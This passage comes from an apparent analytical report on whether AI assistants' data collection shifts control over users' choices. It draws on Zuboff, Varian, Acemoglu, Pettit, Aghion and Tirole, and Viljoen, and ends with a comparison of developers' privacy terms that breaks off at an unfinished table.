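Most of these harms also don't impair the person's judgement. The refused borrower has fewer options, and the cloned actor has lost control of their reputation, but both can still think clearly about what to do. The social network comes closest to influencing choices directly, because it selects what a person sees.

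Consent also requires a real alternative. In 2019 Germany's competition authority decided that Facebook had abused its dominance by requiring its users to let it collect their data on other sites and apps. The objection that users lack a choice is weaker against AI assistants as long as people can choose between ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI.

Pistilli and Trevelin still see value in consent. They praise Apple's health tools, which let users decide which data to share, with whom and for what purpose. They also see promise in Catherine Flick's idea of treating consent as a waiver of ordinary expectations instead of an exercise of autonomy. A patient who agrees to surgery waives her expectation that nobody will cut her, but only for that operation. Similarly, a user who agrees to training might waive the expectation that a company will not learn from her messages, but still expect it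 not to use them against her. This would put more of the burden on developers, because their duties would no longer depend on how well users had foreseen the ways their data could be used.

### When the recorder is also the adviser

The arguments from disclosure and consent cover how a company might obtain a record unfairly, but not how it could use the record to influence anyone. In the advertising business Zuboff described, the platform predicted users' behavior and the advertiser supplied the message. An assistant could do both, and could also discuss the purchase with the buyer.

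Chaudhary and the historian Jonnie Penn call the market that might result the intention economy. In the attention economy, advertisers pay for people's attention, either now or later, as with a billboard booked for next month. In an intention economy, they would bid for influence over what people are planning to do. Conversable Economist's *Will AI Bring an Intention Economy* (2025) reproduces the main example, in which an assistant reminds a user that she had mentioned feeling overworked and offers to book the film ticket they had talked about. The system would use a film company's bid and data on her age, politics, vocabulary and taste for flattery to choose the words most likely to make the sale. Chaudhary and Penn note that Zuboff had already described such an assistant in 2019, as a "market avatar" that steers conversation on behalf of others.

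Unlike a billboard, an assistant could reply when the mattress buyer thinks a bed is too expensive. If it remembered that she has $400, it could offer to spread the cost over a year. This ability to use what it knows about her in a reply is the most clearly new part of the case, but it is a reason for concern only if the assistant works for someone other than the buyer. A financial adviser who keeps a detailed file on a client is doing the job properly, but one who also takes commission has a motive to use the file against the client, and a better file makes that easier.

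Chaudhary and Penn support the forecast with statements and releases from technology companies. In 2023 OpenAI asked for "data that expresses human intention", and a director at Shopify, whose software runs online shops, said that chatbots were coming in to get the user's intent explicitly. In 2021 Meta published a dataset for recognising human intent, and in 2024 Apple gave app makers tools to predict users' actions. These examples are weak evidence of a market for data about intent. An assistant has to work out what people intend in order to help them, so a company that wanted only to be useful would also collect such data. The Shopify remark is the most suggestive, because the company's customers are sellers.

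Chaudhary and Penn themselves called the intention economy "more aspiration than reality" when their paper came out at the end of 2024. Conversable Economist also doubts that it would be fundamentally new, noting that Vance Packard described hidden commercial persuasion in 1957. Chaudhary and Penn answer that assistants could act on people's higher-order wishes, or what people "want to want". The mattress buyer wants a mattress, but she may also want to become someone who saves money, and an assistant that weakened that resolve would change more than one purchase. The distinction is real, but advertisers have long tried to change the sort of person people hope to be. *From Attention Merchants to Intention Architects*, written for Harvard's Shorenstein Center, goes further and describes a hypothetical market in which companies trade derivatives based on what users are about to ask. The company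 statements that Chaudhary and Penn collected show no sign of such a market.

### The four steps applied to assistants

The table lists the feature of assistants that is supposed to satisfy each of Zuboff's steps. "Documents" means company statements, terms or official records, "analogy" means an inference from other products, and "forecast" means something the view's proponents expect.

| Step | Feature of assistants | Support |
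|---|---|---|
| 1. Taking the right to decide | Developers train shared models on conversations, under a consent that cannot foresee the results and is hard to withdraw | Documents on training and its limits; analogy with voice cloning and Target (Pistilli and Trevelin) |
| 2. Collecting surplus | Humanlike conversation draws out motives, worries and plans that have other commercial uses | Documents on what developers collect; analogy with the internet and companion apps (Olof-Ors and Smit) |
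| 3. Selling predictions | Advertisers bid on what a user plans to do | Documents on companies' interest in intent; forecast of the market (Chaudhary and Penn) |
| 4. Changing behaviour | The assistant chooses the moment and the words that make the user follow the plan a buyer has paid for | Forecast (Chaudhary and Penn) |

The forecasts in the last two rows are specific enough to check. In an intention economy, developers would sell access to individuals' stated plans, and an assistant's advice would depend on who bid the most. OpenAI's current practice falls well short of that, since advertisers see only totals and the company says ads do not affect answers. According to the University of Cambridge, Penn thinks these developments are not necessarily bad, but wants the public to understand them while there is still time to choose a different path.

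## The view that users trade their data and stay in charge

Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, treated the recording of users as one side of an exchange when he compared digital assistants with doctors and lawyers. In 2014 he conceded that Google Now had to know a lot about its users and that this worried some of them. Zuboff quotes his reason for sharing such information anyway: "Because I get something in return." He thought people would accept a loss of privacy for a digital assistant's advice, just as they do for a mortgage.

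On this view, the mattress buyer resembles a patient. She mentioned her back because she wanted a mattress to suit it, and she got free advice that took it into account. OpenAI now has a record of the conversation, but she made every decision herself, including whether to mention her back. The case for this view is stronger than it was in 2014, because people can choose between several assistants and researchers have begun to measure what users get from them.

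### What users get, and what they can refuse

To be in charge of a trade, users must be able to turn it down, and many do so in part. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) reports interviews with 19 people, nearly all of them ChatGPT users, and 15 of the 19 had withheld, disguised or generalised information when using chatbots. One gave a false weight when asking for diet advice. Another preferred ChatGPT to Bing's chatbot partly because he had seen targeted marketing after his conversations with Bing.

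People also choose to pay for privacy in hypothetical purchases. In an experiment in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), respondents chose between imaginary subscriptions that differed in price and in how the company treated their conversations. Their choices implied that they would pay $11.20 a month to stop human reviewers from reading their chats, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their chats out of training.

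Users also get a lot in return, on average. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American adults how much money they would want to give up all AI chatbots for a month. The mean in March 2026 was $124.50, or about $172 billion a year across 115 million adult users. The median was only $11.40, so a fairly small group seems to get most of the benefit.

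Many users want answers that suit them personally, and an assistant can't provide those without knowing something about them. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to 530 people from 52 countries who had described their ideal AI two years earlier. The share who wanted personalised guidance had grown from 42.2% to 49.8%, and no other wish had become significantly more common. People also set limits on the trade. Respondents in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) would share their chatbot history for more personal answers, but not their search history, their email or the data on their devices, even when offered a premium subscription worth $200 a month.

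It is less clear that personalisation gives people what they hope for. Kirk and colleagues had participants talk to four models without knowing which was which. Participants liked the model tuned to their own past ratings, but they liked one tuned to everyone's pooled ratings almost as much. They would have paid $0.43 a week more for the first than for an ordinary model, and $0.33 more for the second. A model given a written description of the user, which is roughly how memory works in commercial products, did worse than the ordinary one, largely because its answers were shorter. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind trial in which 992 people received relationship advice from an AI over five days. Participants whose model knew about them rated it no more useful or competent than other participants rated a generic model. Both experiments used simpler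 systems than a product that can read a user's email, so they may understate the benefit. But they suggest that users could get much of what they like without giving up a personal profile.

Zuboff's theory partly supports the trade view, because its definition of surplus excludes data that a firm uses to improve its service. So when OpenAI uses the mattress buyer's thumbs up to improve ChatGPT, it takes no surplus from her. This defence works as long as the improvement benefits the people whose chats made it possible, but it is weaker if the developer mainly gains a better model to sell to others. One interviewee in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* thought that OpenAI should leave his messages out of training because he already paid for ChatGPT.

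A shared model trained on millions of chats is also very different from a file, because it has no section about the mattress buyer. However, models sometimes memorise pieces of their training data. The paying customer who objected to training had once typed a classmate's name into a coding assistant, which completed it with the classmate's school ID. People appear to mind training least, since they would pay about a quarter as much to avoid it as to avoid human readers. But only three of the 19 interviewees mentioned the risk of memorisation before the interviewers explained it, so some people may put a low price on avoiding training because they don't know the risk.

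### Doctors, lawyers and necessary tools

Zuboff's reply, that doctors and lawyers answer to the law and to clients they depend on, shows a gap in Varian's argument. The benefit a patient gets explains why she talks to her doctor, but not why it is safe to do so. If a doctor sold a mattress company a list of patients with bad backs, the good treatment they had received would not excuse it. Data protection laws now regulate how developers handle records, but they do not give developers a doctor's duty to act in the interest of the person who confided in them.

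A defender of the trade could say that most exchanges need no such duty, since people tell hairdressers and car dealers all sorts of things without one. But they usually tell them less, and an assistant's usefulness depends on people telling it more. The more an assistant knows of what a doctor or lawyer would know, the more strongly Varian's comparison supports giving its developer similar obligations.

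Zuboff also objects that people should not have to choose between their privacy and a tool they need. She calls the choice a "Faustian pact" and denies that it is legitimate. Part of her case draws on Varian's own argument that ordinary people will want what the rich already have. Rich people have personal assistants, so he expected that everyone would soon want a digital one. Zuboff connects this to Adam Smith's observation that luxuries can become necessities as customs change. If Varian is right, refusing will become harder as assistants become more useful.

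Some users already feel that they have little choice. One interviewee in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* could not imagine working without ChatGPT, though he also called the loss of privacy a fair exchange, in the remark that gave the paper its title. Another wanted financial advice but was never comfortable describing his income and children, so he kept to generalities, got unhelpful answers and gave up. Nine of the 19 interviewees partly justified sharing personal details by saying that their data was out there anyway, which sounds more like resignation than a bargain. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025), an analysis of problems reported by chatbot users, found that some put up with a lack of openness in return for other benefits, while others had to accept the collection of personal data before they could use basic functions of chatbots such as Gemini.

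Most people can still do without an assistant, however. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' median means that half of users would give up every chatbot for a month for $11.40 or less, and few people would give up their electricity or phone for that. The median had risen from $3.40 in eight months, which fits Varian's prediction. But according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, a running update of the estimates, higher individual valuations were no longer the main source of growth between March and July 2026. Zuboff's objection therefore applies best to the minority who rely heavily on assistants, though it may come to apply to many more.

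She is also right that people who accept the trade can still care about privacy. In the experiment reported in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), people who chose AI personalisation were willing to pay for a label that guaranteed no data leak, and on average they paid more than the protection was worth. Real companies can rarely offer such a guarantee, and the cost of a leak is much harder to calculate outside an experiment.

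### When other people's data give you away

So far the argument has been about one person dealing with one company. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Too Much Data*, built a mathematical model in which a person who shares her data also reveals something about other people. Economists call a cost that a deal imposes on outsiders an externality. Varian and others had argued that markets produce too little data sharing, while Acemoglu and colleagues concluded that they can produce too much. (They thank Varian for his comments, and Google was among their funders.)

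Suppose the mattress buyer has a sister with similar habits, and a platform wants to predict how far above or below average each of them will spend on a mattress. The two figures have a correlation of 0.9, where 1 would mean that either figure exactly determined the other. If the sister sells her figure, the platform's best guess for the buyer is 0.9 times that figure. This guess explains 81% of the variance in the buyer's figure (the square of the correlation, 0.9 × 0.9) before the buyer reveals anything, so by refusing she protects only the remaining 19%.

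Suppose each sister would want $10 to reveal her figure to a platform that knew nothing about her. Once one sister has sold, the other has only 19% of her privacy left to sell, so she will accept $1.90. The same reasoning applies to both sisters, so the platform can buy both figures for $3.80, much less than the $10 it would have paid for one figure alone. Each sister gives up privacy she values at $10 and receives $1.90, so she is $8.10 worse off than if neither had sold. Neither made a mistake, though, because a sister who refused while the other sold would still have lost $8.10 of privacy and received nothing.

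This outcome occurs only if each sister expects the other to sell. If each expected the other to refuse, both would hold out for $10. Acemoglu and colleagues assume the platform can bring about whichever outcome it prefers. That seems reasonable for a service with a billion users, who have no practical way to agree to hold out together.

The full model also adds noise, so each person's data reveal her only imprecisely. At a correlation of 0.9, each sister would then accept about 22% of what complete privacy is worth to her, compared with 50% if she were the only one selling. Buying from both still costs the platform less than buying from one, and the platform will buy even if the sisters value their privacy at up to 2.8 times what the information is worth to it. Buying from both is cheaper whenever the correlation is above roughly 0.85. The sale does more harm than good overall whenever the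 sisters value their privacy more than the platform values the information.

Acemoglu and colleagues count a free service as a form of payment, so a free assistant can be the price of a user's data. If other people's sharing means that refusing would do almost nothing to protect her privacy, her acceptance of a low price is poor evidence that she cares little about privacy. This weakens the strongest point in Varian's argument, that people accept the exchange.

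Data markets do not always fail in the model. If the data of people who value their privacy highly are unrelated to anyone else's, the market gives the best overall result. If everyone values privacy less than the platform values their data, sharing is also best for society, although the platform may keep most of the gain. But in an example with two groups of ten people, one of which cared much more about privacy than the other, even quite weak correlations between the groups' data made the whole market harmful.

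Competition does not solve the problem either. When Acemoglu and colleagues add a second platform to their model, some users may move to it so that others reveal less about them, and everyone then loses some of the benefit of being on the same service. This loss matters more for social networks than for assistants, because the mattress buyer's advice is no worse if her friends use Claude. So leaving may be a better option for users of assistants than for users in the model.

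### What one person's consent can settle

Data externalities make the shared model less reassuring. It contains no file on the mattress buyer, but a developer can still learn from other people how someone who sleeps badly and has $400 to spare is likely to behave. Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that her own data might add little. Their participants would pay extra for a model tuned to them, and about three quarters as much extra for one tuned on other people's ratings. But the study measured which answers people liked, and predicting what someone will buy may require knowing more about that person.

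Sometimes a user reveals someone else's information directly, so no correlation is needed to infer it. One ChatGPT conversation analysed for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* contained a user's correspondence about poor living conditions, with the name, email address and phone number of the staff member handling the complaint. Two interviewees were wary of sharing such details, and one reason they gave was "That's not my decision to make." Another had uploaded research data with people's full names but disliked the idea of anyone doing the same to her.

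Refusal still gives the mattress buyer some protection that the economic model leaves out. A prediction about her can affect her choices only if someone can use it on her. If she never opens ChatGPT, OpenAI cannot recommend a mattress to her there, however well it could guess which one she would buy. By staying away, she may therefore keep more control over her choices than over what companies can infer about her.

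Suppose that she does use it, understands that OpenAI stores her messages, and thinks the advice is worth it. Her consent is then real, and it would be condescending to tell her that she has been robbed. But she can agree only for herself. When millions of people make the same sensible decision, the developer can predict the behavior of whole groups, including people who refused, much like the lender's algorithm trained on other people's histories. Similarly, a worker may freely accept low pay because plenty of others would take the job, but the signed contract doesn't show that workers and employers have equal power.

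Workers deal with this by bargaining together, and Acemoglu and colleagues also look for a collective remedy. In theory a government could tax each person's data according to how much it reveals about others, but it would need to know far too much about everybody to set the rates. Acemoglu and colleagues prefer a mediator that would collect everyone's data and remove whatever could expose the people who had declined to share before passing the rest to the platform. The sister could then sell her figure without giving away the buyer's. The mediator would hold even the data of people who refused, so the scheme works only if everyone can trust it, and they do not try to solve that problem.

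## Views on which control shifts although users keep every right

A mediator that held everybody's data could expose any of them, even if it never did. People might reasonably dislike being subject to that power without thinking that the mediator had stolen anything. The same worry applies to developers. The mattress buyer may keep all her rights, including the rights to delete her chats and to buy nothing, while part of the control over what she does passes to someone else. Philosophers, economists and lawyers have explained in different ways how that could happen.

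### Power that nobody uses

Roman writers described a slave whose kindly master lets him do as he pleases. The slave can do so only because the master allows it, and the master could change his mind at any time. The philosopher Philip Pettit builds a theory of freedom on such cases in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*. The theory, which is called republican after the Roman republic, holds that a person is free in a choice only if nobody else can interfere with it at will. Pettit calls the opposite condition domination.

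Two older theories help explain Pettit's. Thomas Hobbes thought that people are unfree only when something stops them from doing what they want. Isaiah Berlin saw that, on this view, a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison, so he compared freedom to a row of open doors, including doors that a person doesn't want to go through. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who could shut any of the doors whenever he liked. People then go through them by his permission, even if he has never shut one. Pettit calls this standby control.

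A doorkeeper can interfere with a choice by removing an option, penalizing it, or misrepresenting it through lies or manipulation. An offer that a person can refuse is not interference, because it only adds an option, so neither the labelled mattress ad nor a discount would dominate the buyer. But if the assistant made a cheap mattress sound worse than it was, it would interfere with her choice even though every mattress remained on sale. If OpenAI could have its model do this at will, the company would have standby control over her choice even if it never did so.

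In IAI's *The big brotherhood of digital giants is taking away our freedom*, Pettit applies the idea to Google and Facebook. He compares their users to Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, whose doting husband Torvald lets her do whatever she likes. A company that tracks people could reveal their embarrassing searches, penalise them for careless spending, or report their contacts to a government. Even if it has no wish to, its users depend on its goodwill. Being careful doesn't free them, because people who are careful for fear of exposure have already begun to censor themselves, and a company can mistake an innocent person for a suspicious one. Pettit concludes that calling this a loss of privacy understates the problem, because the watcher also has power over the people it watches.

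Pettit's examples in that essay are about exposure and punishment, which depend on records, because a company that has no record of a search cannot reveal it. A developer could steer users without storing anything about them, for example by telling its model to praise one brand to everybody. Stored conversations would let it choose whom to steer, when, and with which argument. Collecting data therefore creates the power to expose people, but it only strengthens the power to steer them, which a developer already has if its model gives advice.

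Maas, in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, argues that people's fears about surveillance capitalism are best understood as fears of domination. Hoeksema, in *A Republican Perspective on Digital Domination*, argues that platforms also have indirect power over people, because they shape the social and economic structures of the digital world. *Digital Domination* (2025) extends the charge of domination to AI, on the grounds that algorithms can influence people's thinking without their noticing and that technology companies move too fast for states to hold them to account.

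The claim about unnoticed influence needs evidence. Under Pettit's theory, critics don't have to show that a developer has used its power over users, but they do have to show that it has such power. If assistants could not change what people buy, OpenAI would have no power to steer the mattress buyer, although it could still expose what she had told it.

### Is every doctor a master?

If the mere ability to interfere amounts to domination, then almost everyone dominates almost everyone else, and the charge does not distinguish AI developers from others. Doctors, for example, know more than their patients, keep their secrets and could easily mislead them, and banks can freeze accounts.

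Republicans answer that power dominates only when it is uncontrolled, or "arbitrary" in the older vocabulary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives two accounts of this control. On the procedural account, power is not arbitrary if effective rules known to everyone concerned reliably control it. On the democratic account, the people subject to the power must control it themselves. In Pettit's example, Andrea gives Bob the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can refuse her a drink, but he is not her master because he does so on her instructions.

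A doctor's power passes both tests reasonably well. Doctors face the professional sanctions and laws that Zuboff pointed to, and patients can get a second opinion or refuse treatment. Pettit does not require perfect protection. He counts people as free if they can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, and he includes consumer law and class actions among the ways to achieve this.

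Similar checks on the developer of an assistant protect users only partly. OpenAI's promise to keep ads from influencing answers is better protection than Torvald's good mood, since a company that breaks such a promise may be deceiving its customers. But OpenAI wrote the promise and can change it, whereas Bob can't rewrite Andrea's instructions. A law against deception would also miss a good deal of steering, because an answer can name one brand first and dwell on the drawbacks of another while every sentence in it is true. Legal protection also varies from place to place. When the EU was still preparing its AI Act, Noema's *Digital Technology Demands A New Political Philosophy* pointed out that the United States, where the mattress buyer lives, had no general data protection law.

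Even well-written rules of this kind would not reliably control developers without audits to check that companies follow them. The mattress buyer sees one answer and cannot compare it with the one she would have got from an assistant with no interest in the sale. Only someone who could read the model's instructions or compare the answers given to many users would notice a tilt.

The remaining safeguard is users' ability to leave, which Doctorow thought would discipline companies. Pettit thinks that switching companies is no cure, just as Ibsen's Nora would gain little by divorcing Torvald and marrying another man with the same powers. He says that no company has an incentive to offer people security, because advertisers pay to target them. This reason is weaker for a developer funded by subscriptions, although such a developer could still steer users. The comparison with marriage also exaggerates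 how hard it is to leave, since most users could still do without chatbots fairly easily, while few wives in Ibsen's Norway could have done without marriage.

For most users, then, any domination is probably slight. It is greater for people who have told an assistant something that could seriously harm them if others knew it, or who can't do their jobs without one. Pettit can accept this, since he thinks domination varies with how easily someone can interfere, by what means, and for how long the power lasts.

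Some philosophers doubt that domination is anything more than a risk of interference. They would say that if OpenAI is very unlikely to steer its users, those users are nearly as free as they could be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the republican reply that a slave with a sweet-tempered master also runs a low risk and is still a slave, so reform should aim to reduce the master's power rather than make him kinder. I find this convincing about slavery but less so about an assistant that might steer someone's choice of mattress, where a small risk of a slightly worse purchase may be all there is to worry about. Still, the reply explains why a developer's good record does not settle whether it dominates its users.

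### Whose proposal decides

Even when nobody threatens to interfere, a person may have the right to decide something while someone else's judgement settles it. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, "the effective control over decisions". Shareholders, for instance, have formal authority over a company's directors but often little control over them.

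In their model, a principal has the right to choose among several projects, and an agent advises her. At first neither knows which project is good, and some are bad enough that doing nothing is better than picking at random. The principal has probability E of learning what every project is worth to her and to the agent, and the agent has probability e of learning the same things. Each can raise their own probability by making more effort.

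There are three possible outcomes:

- With probability E, the principal is informed and picks the project that is best for her.
- With probability (1 − E)e, she is uninformed and the agent is informed. He proposes his own favourite, and she approves it because she expects it to be better than nothing.
- With probability (1 − E)(1 − e), neither is informed and nothing happens.

The agent has real authority in the second case. The principal could overrule him, but she has no reason to.

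Aghion and Tirole wrote about managers and subordinates. This report's application of their model to AI assistants is new, and their paper provides no evidence for it. Here the mattress buyer is the principal, the agent is the assistant together with the developer whose interests it may serve, and the projects are mattresses. If E is 0.3 and e is 0.9, she finds the best mattress herself 30% of the time, the assistant's proposal decides 63% of the time (0.7 × 0.9), and she buys nothing the remaining 7% of the time. She makes every purchase herself, so she keeps full formal authority throughout.

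The data she supplies raise e, because an assistant that has data on her back, her budget and her sleep is more likely to work out what each mattress would be worth to her. If it had less data and e were 0.5, its proposal would determine her choice only 35% of the time, assuming she made the same effort in both cases.

She probably wouldn't make the same effort. By shopping around, she gains the difference between the best mattress and what she could expect from relying on the assistant. The better informed the assistant is, the smaller this difference becomes, so she does less research. Aghion and Tirole derive this result for principals in general. Data can therefore shift control twice, first by improving the assistant's knowledge and then by giving her less reason to improve her own.

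Whether she is better or worse off depends on how far the assistant's interests agree with hers. Aghion and Tirole measure this by a number α, the share of her best possible gain that she gets on average when the agent's favourite is chosen. Suppose that the best mattress would be worth $100 more to her than its price, and that she believes α to be 0.8, so that she expects $80 from the assistant's favourite. Suppose also that learning enough to be right with probability E costs her about $47 × E² in time and trouble. Choosing her effort sensibly would then lead to these results:

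| | Assistant knows little about her (e = 0.5) | Assistant knows a lot about her (e = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| She finds the best mattress herself | 64% | 30% |
| The assistant's proposal decides | 18% | 63% |
| She buys nothing | 18% | 7% |
| Her average net gain if she is right about α | $59 | $76 |
| Her average net gain if the assistant's favourite really costs her $20 | $41 | $13 |

If she is right to trust the assistant, she loses a lot of control and gains $17. People often make this exchange with good accountants and plumbers. If the mattress the assistant favours is a bad buy that leaves her $20 worse off than buying none, the same data cost her $28. The assistant's knowledge gives it the same real authority in both cases, and only its interests differ.

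In Aghion and Tirole's main model, the principal knows α, and α is always positive, so a better informed adviser never makes her worse off. The harm in the last row comes from misplaced trust, which the main model leaves out. A plausible case is an assistant that sounds friendly while a mattress company pays for its proposals. Aghion and Tirole mention that a principal can bring an agent's interests closer to hers by setting rules for what he may do, and a ban on paid recommendations would be such a rule.

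Their model also implies that a well-informed agent may prefer to keep the principal ignorant. Suppose he has information that would make it easier for her to investigate. If she becomes informed, she chooses her own favourite and he gets only a share, β, of his best possible benefit, so he will hand over the information only if β is greater than e. An assistant with e at 0.9 would therefore have a selfish reason to help the buyer compare mattresses only if her favourite gave its developer more than 90% of what its own favourite would. This condition becomes harder to meet as the assistant learns more about her. The model does not show that developers act on such reasons, but it does show that a developer could have a motive to help someone decide without helping her check the advice.

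Principals also rely more on agents when they have too many decisions to make or too little time. A woman who asks the same assistant about her sleep, budget and shopping has less attention for each, and at 3:10 a.m. she may not want to read mattress reviews. Neither condition depends on her data, so much of an assistant's real authority may come from being convenient.

The model simplifies real purchases by treating people as either fully informed or completely ignorant, which leaves out the partial knowledge that lets a buyer notice a silly recommendation. Its agent also works for the principal, whereas the buyer did not hire OpenAI in any ordinary sense. The 63% figure illustrates how control can shift while rights stay the same, but it is not an estimate of how often this happens.

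### What data reveal about people like her

The assistant's information about the mattress buyer can come from other people. In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen (2021) argues that companies collect data mainly to learn how people resemble one another, then apply what they learn to anyone with the same features. She calls a person's link to the company that records them a vertical relation, and their links to everyone who shares the relevant features horizontal relations. Privacy law deals mostly with vertical relations.

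In 2018 privacy activists reported that the FBI had let 19 corporate and academic groups use pictures of prisoners' tattoos to develop recognition software. Viljoen's main example is a hypothetical company that does this with a database that includes the tattoo of a prisoner, Adam. Police use the software to detain Ben, who has the same tattoo, as a suspected gang member. If Adam could refuse to have his tattoo recorded, he would probably do so, and Ben would benefit.

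Viljoen then changes the story so that Adam has left his gang and regrets joining it. He posts his tattoo on a website for enthusiasts, labels it as a gang sign and hopes that it will help to identify other members. The company buys the website and trains its software on the pictures. Adam has consented, and he approves of the result. Ben is still detained, and no right given to Adam would have helped Ben, who is affected by what the data are used to infer about him, whoever supplied them.

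This is why Viljoen rejects both of the usual remedies. The first is ownership, which would let people sell their data or collect a dividend. Paying Adam would not help Ben, and payment would encourage people to share more, with the most pressure on those who need the money. It would also bring in little, because one person's data are worth almost nothing alone. The second remedy is to treat personal data as an extension of the person, protected by rights that nobody can sign away. Viljoen thinks this protects people better, but it would still protect Adam only from the use of his own data and would not protect Ben.

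Viljoen puts Zuboff in this second group. Zuboff thinks companies violate people's inner lives merely by turning their experience into data, whereas Viljoen thinks the wrong lies in the relations between people that the data help create, especially when those relations worsen existing inequality. A camera doorbell that films two neighbours, one white and one Black, collects the same kind of data about both, but the Black neighbour faces a greater risk of someone calling the police on them.

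Economists might call Ben's detention an externality, as they do when one person's data reveal something about another. Viljoen accepts that the term is accurate but thinks it makes the effect sound accidental. Factory owners would avoid polluting if they could, but data companies want the connections between people because that is what they are paid for.

The mattress buyer can be in either man's position. In Ben's, she may meet a sales method that worked on other people who sleep badly and have little money, such as a late-night offer of monthly payments. A single conversation would reveal enough to fit the method to her, even if she had turned off her chat history. In Adam's, she helps refine the method for use on the next person who sleeps badly. The method would probably have little effect on a user with plenty of savings, so it would mostly harm people like her.

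As an alternative to individual rights, Viljoen proposes democratic control over which uses of data are legitimate. She imagines a company, Watercorp, that records every household's water use, down to boiling a kettle, and could sell what it learns to advertisers or insurers. She also imagines Waterorg, a public authority in a town threatened by drought, which collects the same intimate data to share out water fairly. A rule based on individual consent treats the two alike, and a few residents who object could undermine Waterorg's plan. Viljoen would judge them by their purposes and by who decided on those purposes.

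The objectors still have a point, because a public body can dominate people too. Under Pettit's test for laws, people who dislike a law should have reason to see it as tough luck rather than the work of someone hostile or indifferent to their interests. This requires that they share equally in control over the lawmakers. A town that voted to watch only its poorest district would fail this test, even if the vote were democratic.

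Viljoen's argument fits training on conversations better than it fits memory. Individual control is a poor remedy for training, because one user's refusal hardly changes anything, but it works fairly well for memories, which the user can delete. Viljoen's worst cases also concern what other people do to someone, such as detaining him, rather than what he chooses. Her theory becomes an argument about control over choices only when a developer uses what it has learned about a group to persuade people in that group.

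### What would count as evidence

Someone who thinks that developers dominate users would look first at what developers are able to do and who could stop them. They would ask whether OpenAI can adjust the answers that one kind of user receives, whether anyone outside the company would notice, and what consequences the company would face if they did. A record of never misusing this power would not show that users were free. Users could be free under effective inspection, even if they followed every recommendation. We can learn little about this from the mattress buyer's behaviour, unless it shows that steering her is impossible.

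The user's behaviour matters much more for real authority. Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority with questionnaires, by checking whom decisions benefit, and by counting how often the boss overrules the subordinate. They add that the count needs correcting, because subordinates don't propose things they expect the boss to reject. For assistants, one could ask how often users reject a recommendation, whether they check it first, and whether they would choose differently after doing their own research. If they would choose the same, the assistant may have real authority and still be serving them well.

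Aghion and Tirole also suggest looking at whom people try to win over, since they court whoever really decides. Developers tell advertisers that decisions take shape in assistants, but this is a sales pitch. It would be stronger evidence if mattress companies began spending money to get an assistant to recommend them, as they already do with shops. Even then, it would show only that the companies believed the assistant had influence.

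Under Viljoen's theory, the evidence would have to cover groups. A researcher could check whether a developer applies patterns from some people's conversations to others, and whether the people harmed by this are already worse off. The researcher could also compare users who allowed training with similar users who refused. If the assistant influenced both groups equally, refusing would not have protected anyone's choices, even if the developer had honoured every refusal.

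## Can users decide what happens to their conversations?

Asking whether a refusal protects users' choices makes sense only if users can refuse. Zuboff's first claim is that firms take over people's right to decide by collecting data without asking. Users of an AI assistant decide what to type, but once they have sent a chat, it is an open question who decides whether the developer trains on it, how long the developer keeps a copy, who else reads it, and whether the user can take it back.

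### What six developers allowed themselves in 2025

*User Privacy and Large Language Models*, a 2025 Stanford University study by King, Klyman and colleagues, compared 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By some estimates, these companies have nearly 90% of the US chatbot market. The researchers started from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, followed its links, and opened an account with each assistant to collect the notices new users see. They coded the text by hand, mostly against the principles of the California Consumer Privacy Act, and noted what each company collects, whether it trains on chats, how long it keeps them and whom it shares them with. A second researcher checked each person's coding.

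All six companies appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. The evidence for Amazon was thin. Its privacy policy did not mention AI training, so King and colleagues relied on a notice inside its Nova assistant. Other companies wrote only that they "may" or "could" train on chats. The researchers took this to mean that the companies do, which is a reasonable guess about companies short of training data. But a privacy policy only shows what a company has reserved the right to do, so nobody could learn from these documents how many chats ended up in a model.

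King and colleagues also found that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept at least some chats indefinitely, but the terms differ. OpenAI keeps an ordinary chat until the user deletes it, whereas Meta keeps information for as long as it needs it for its products, legal obligations or interests.

Google and OpenAI disclosed that people may read chats to improve the models, and Google asked users not to type anything confidential that they would not want a reviewer to see. Only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and similar details from chats before training. Removing these details gives limited protection because people explain their circumstances when they ask for help. Contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta told reporters that they regularly saw identifying information, and the reporters identified at least one person from the chats they were shown.

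Anthropic accepted no users under 18, though it did not check ages at sign-up. Microsoft let teenagers use Copilot but did not train on their chats, and Google trained on teenagers' chats only if they agreed. King and colleagues infer that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI probably trained on teenagers' chats by default, since none of the three described an exception. The inference is weakest for Amazon, because the paper's text and summary table are inconsistent about whether Amazon accepts teenagers.

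Few users could have worked all this out. In nearly every case the researchers found practices in help pages and product notices that the main privacy policy left out, and for OpenAI they had to consult six documents. This supports Zuboff's view that privacy policies are a poor form of consent. Users still have some say, though, because they can switch off training without reading the policies.

### The terms in force now

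Companies change these terms often, so the table gives a date for each. The OpenAI row comes from the company's help pages, including its guide to data controls and *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. The Anthropic row comes mainly from the company's *How long do you store my data?* Microsoft publishes its storage period and opt-out, but the default and its exceptions come from a third-party summary, BAA Atlas' *Does Microsoft Copilot train on your data?* The Meta row relies on King and colleagues. For Google and Meta, the last column gives the Stanford team's general finding about business customers, not either company's own terms.

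| Developer and date | Training on consumer chats | How to refuse | How long it keeps chats | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
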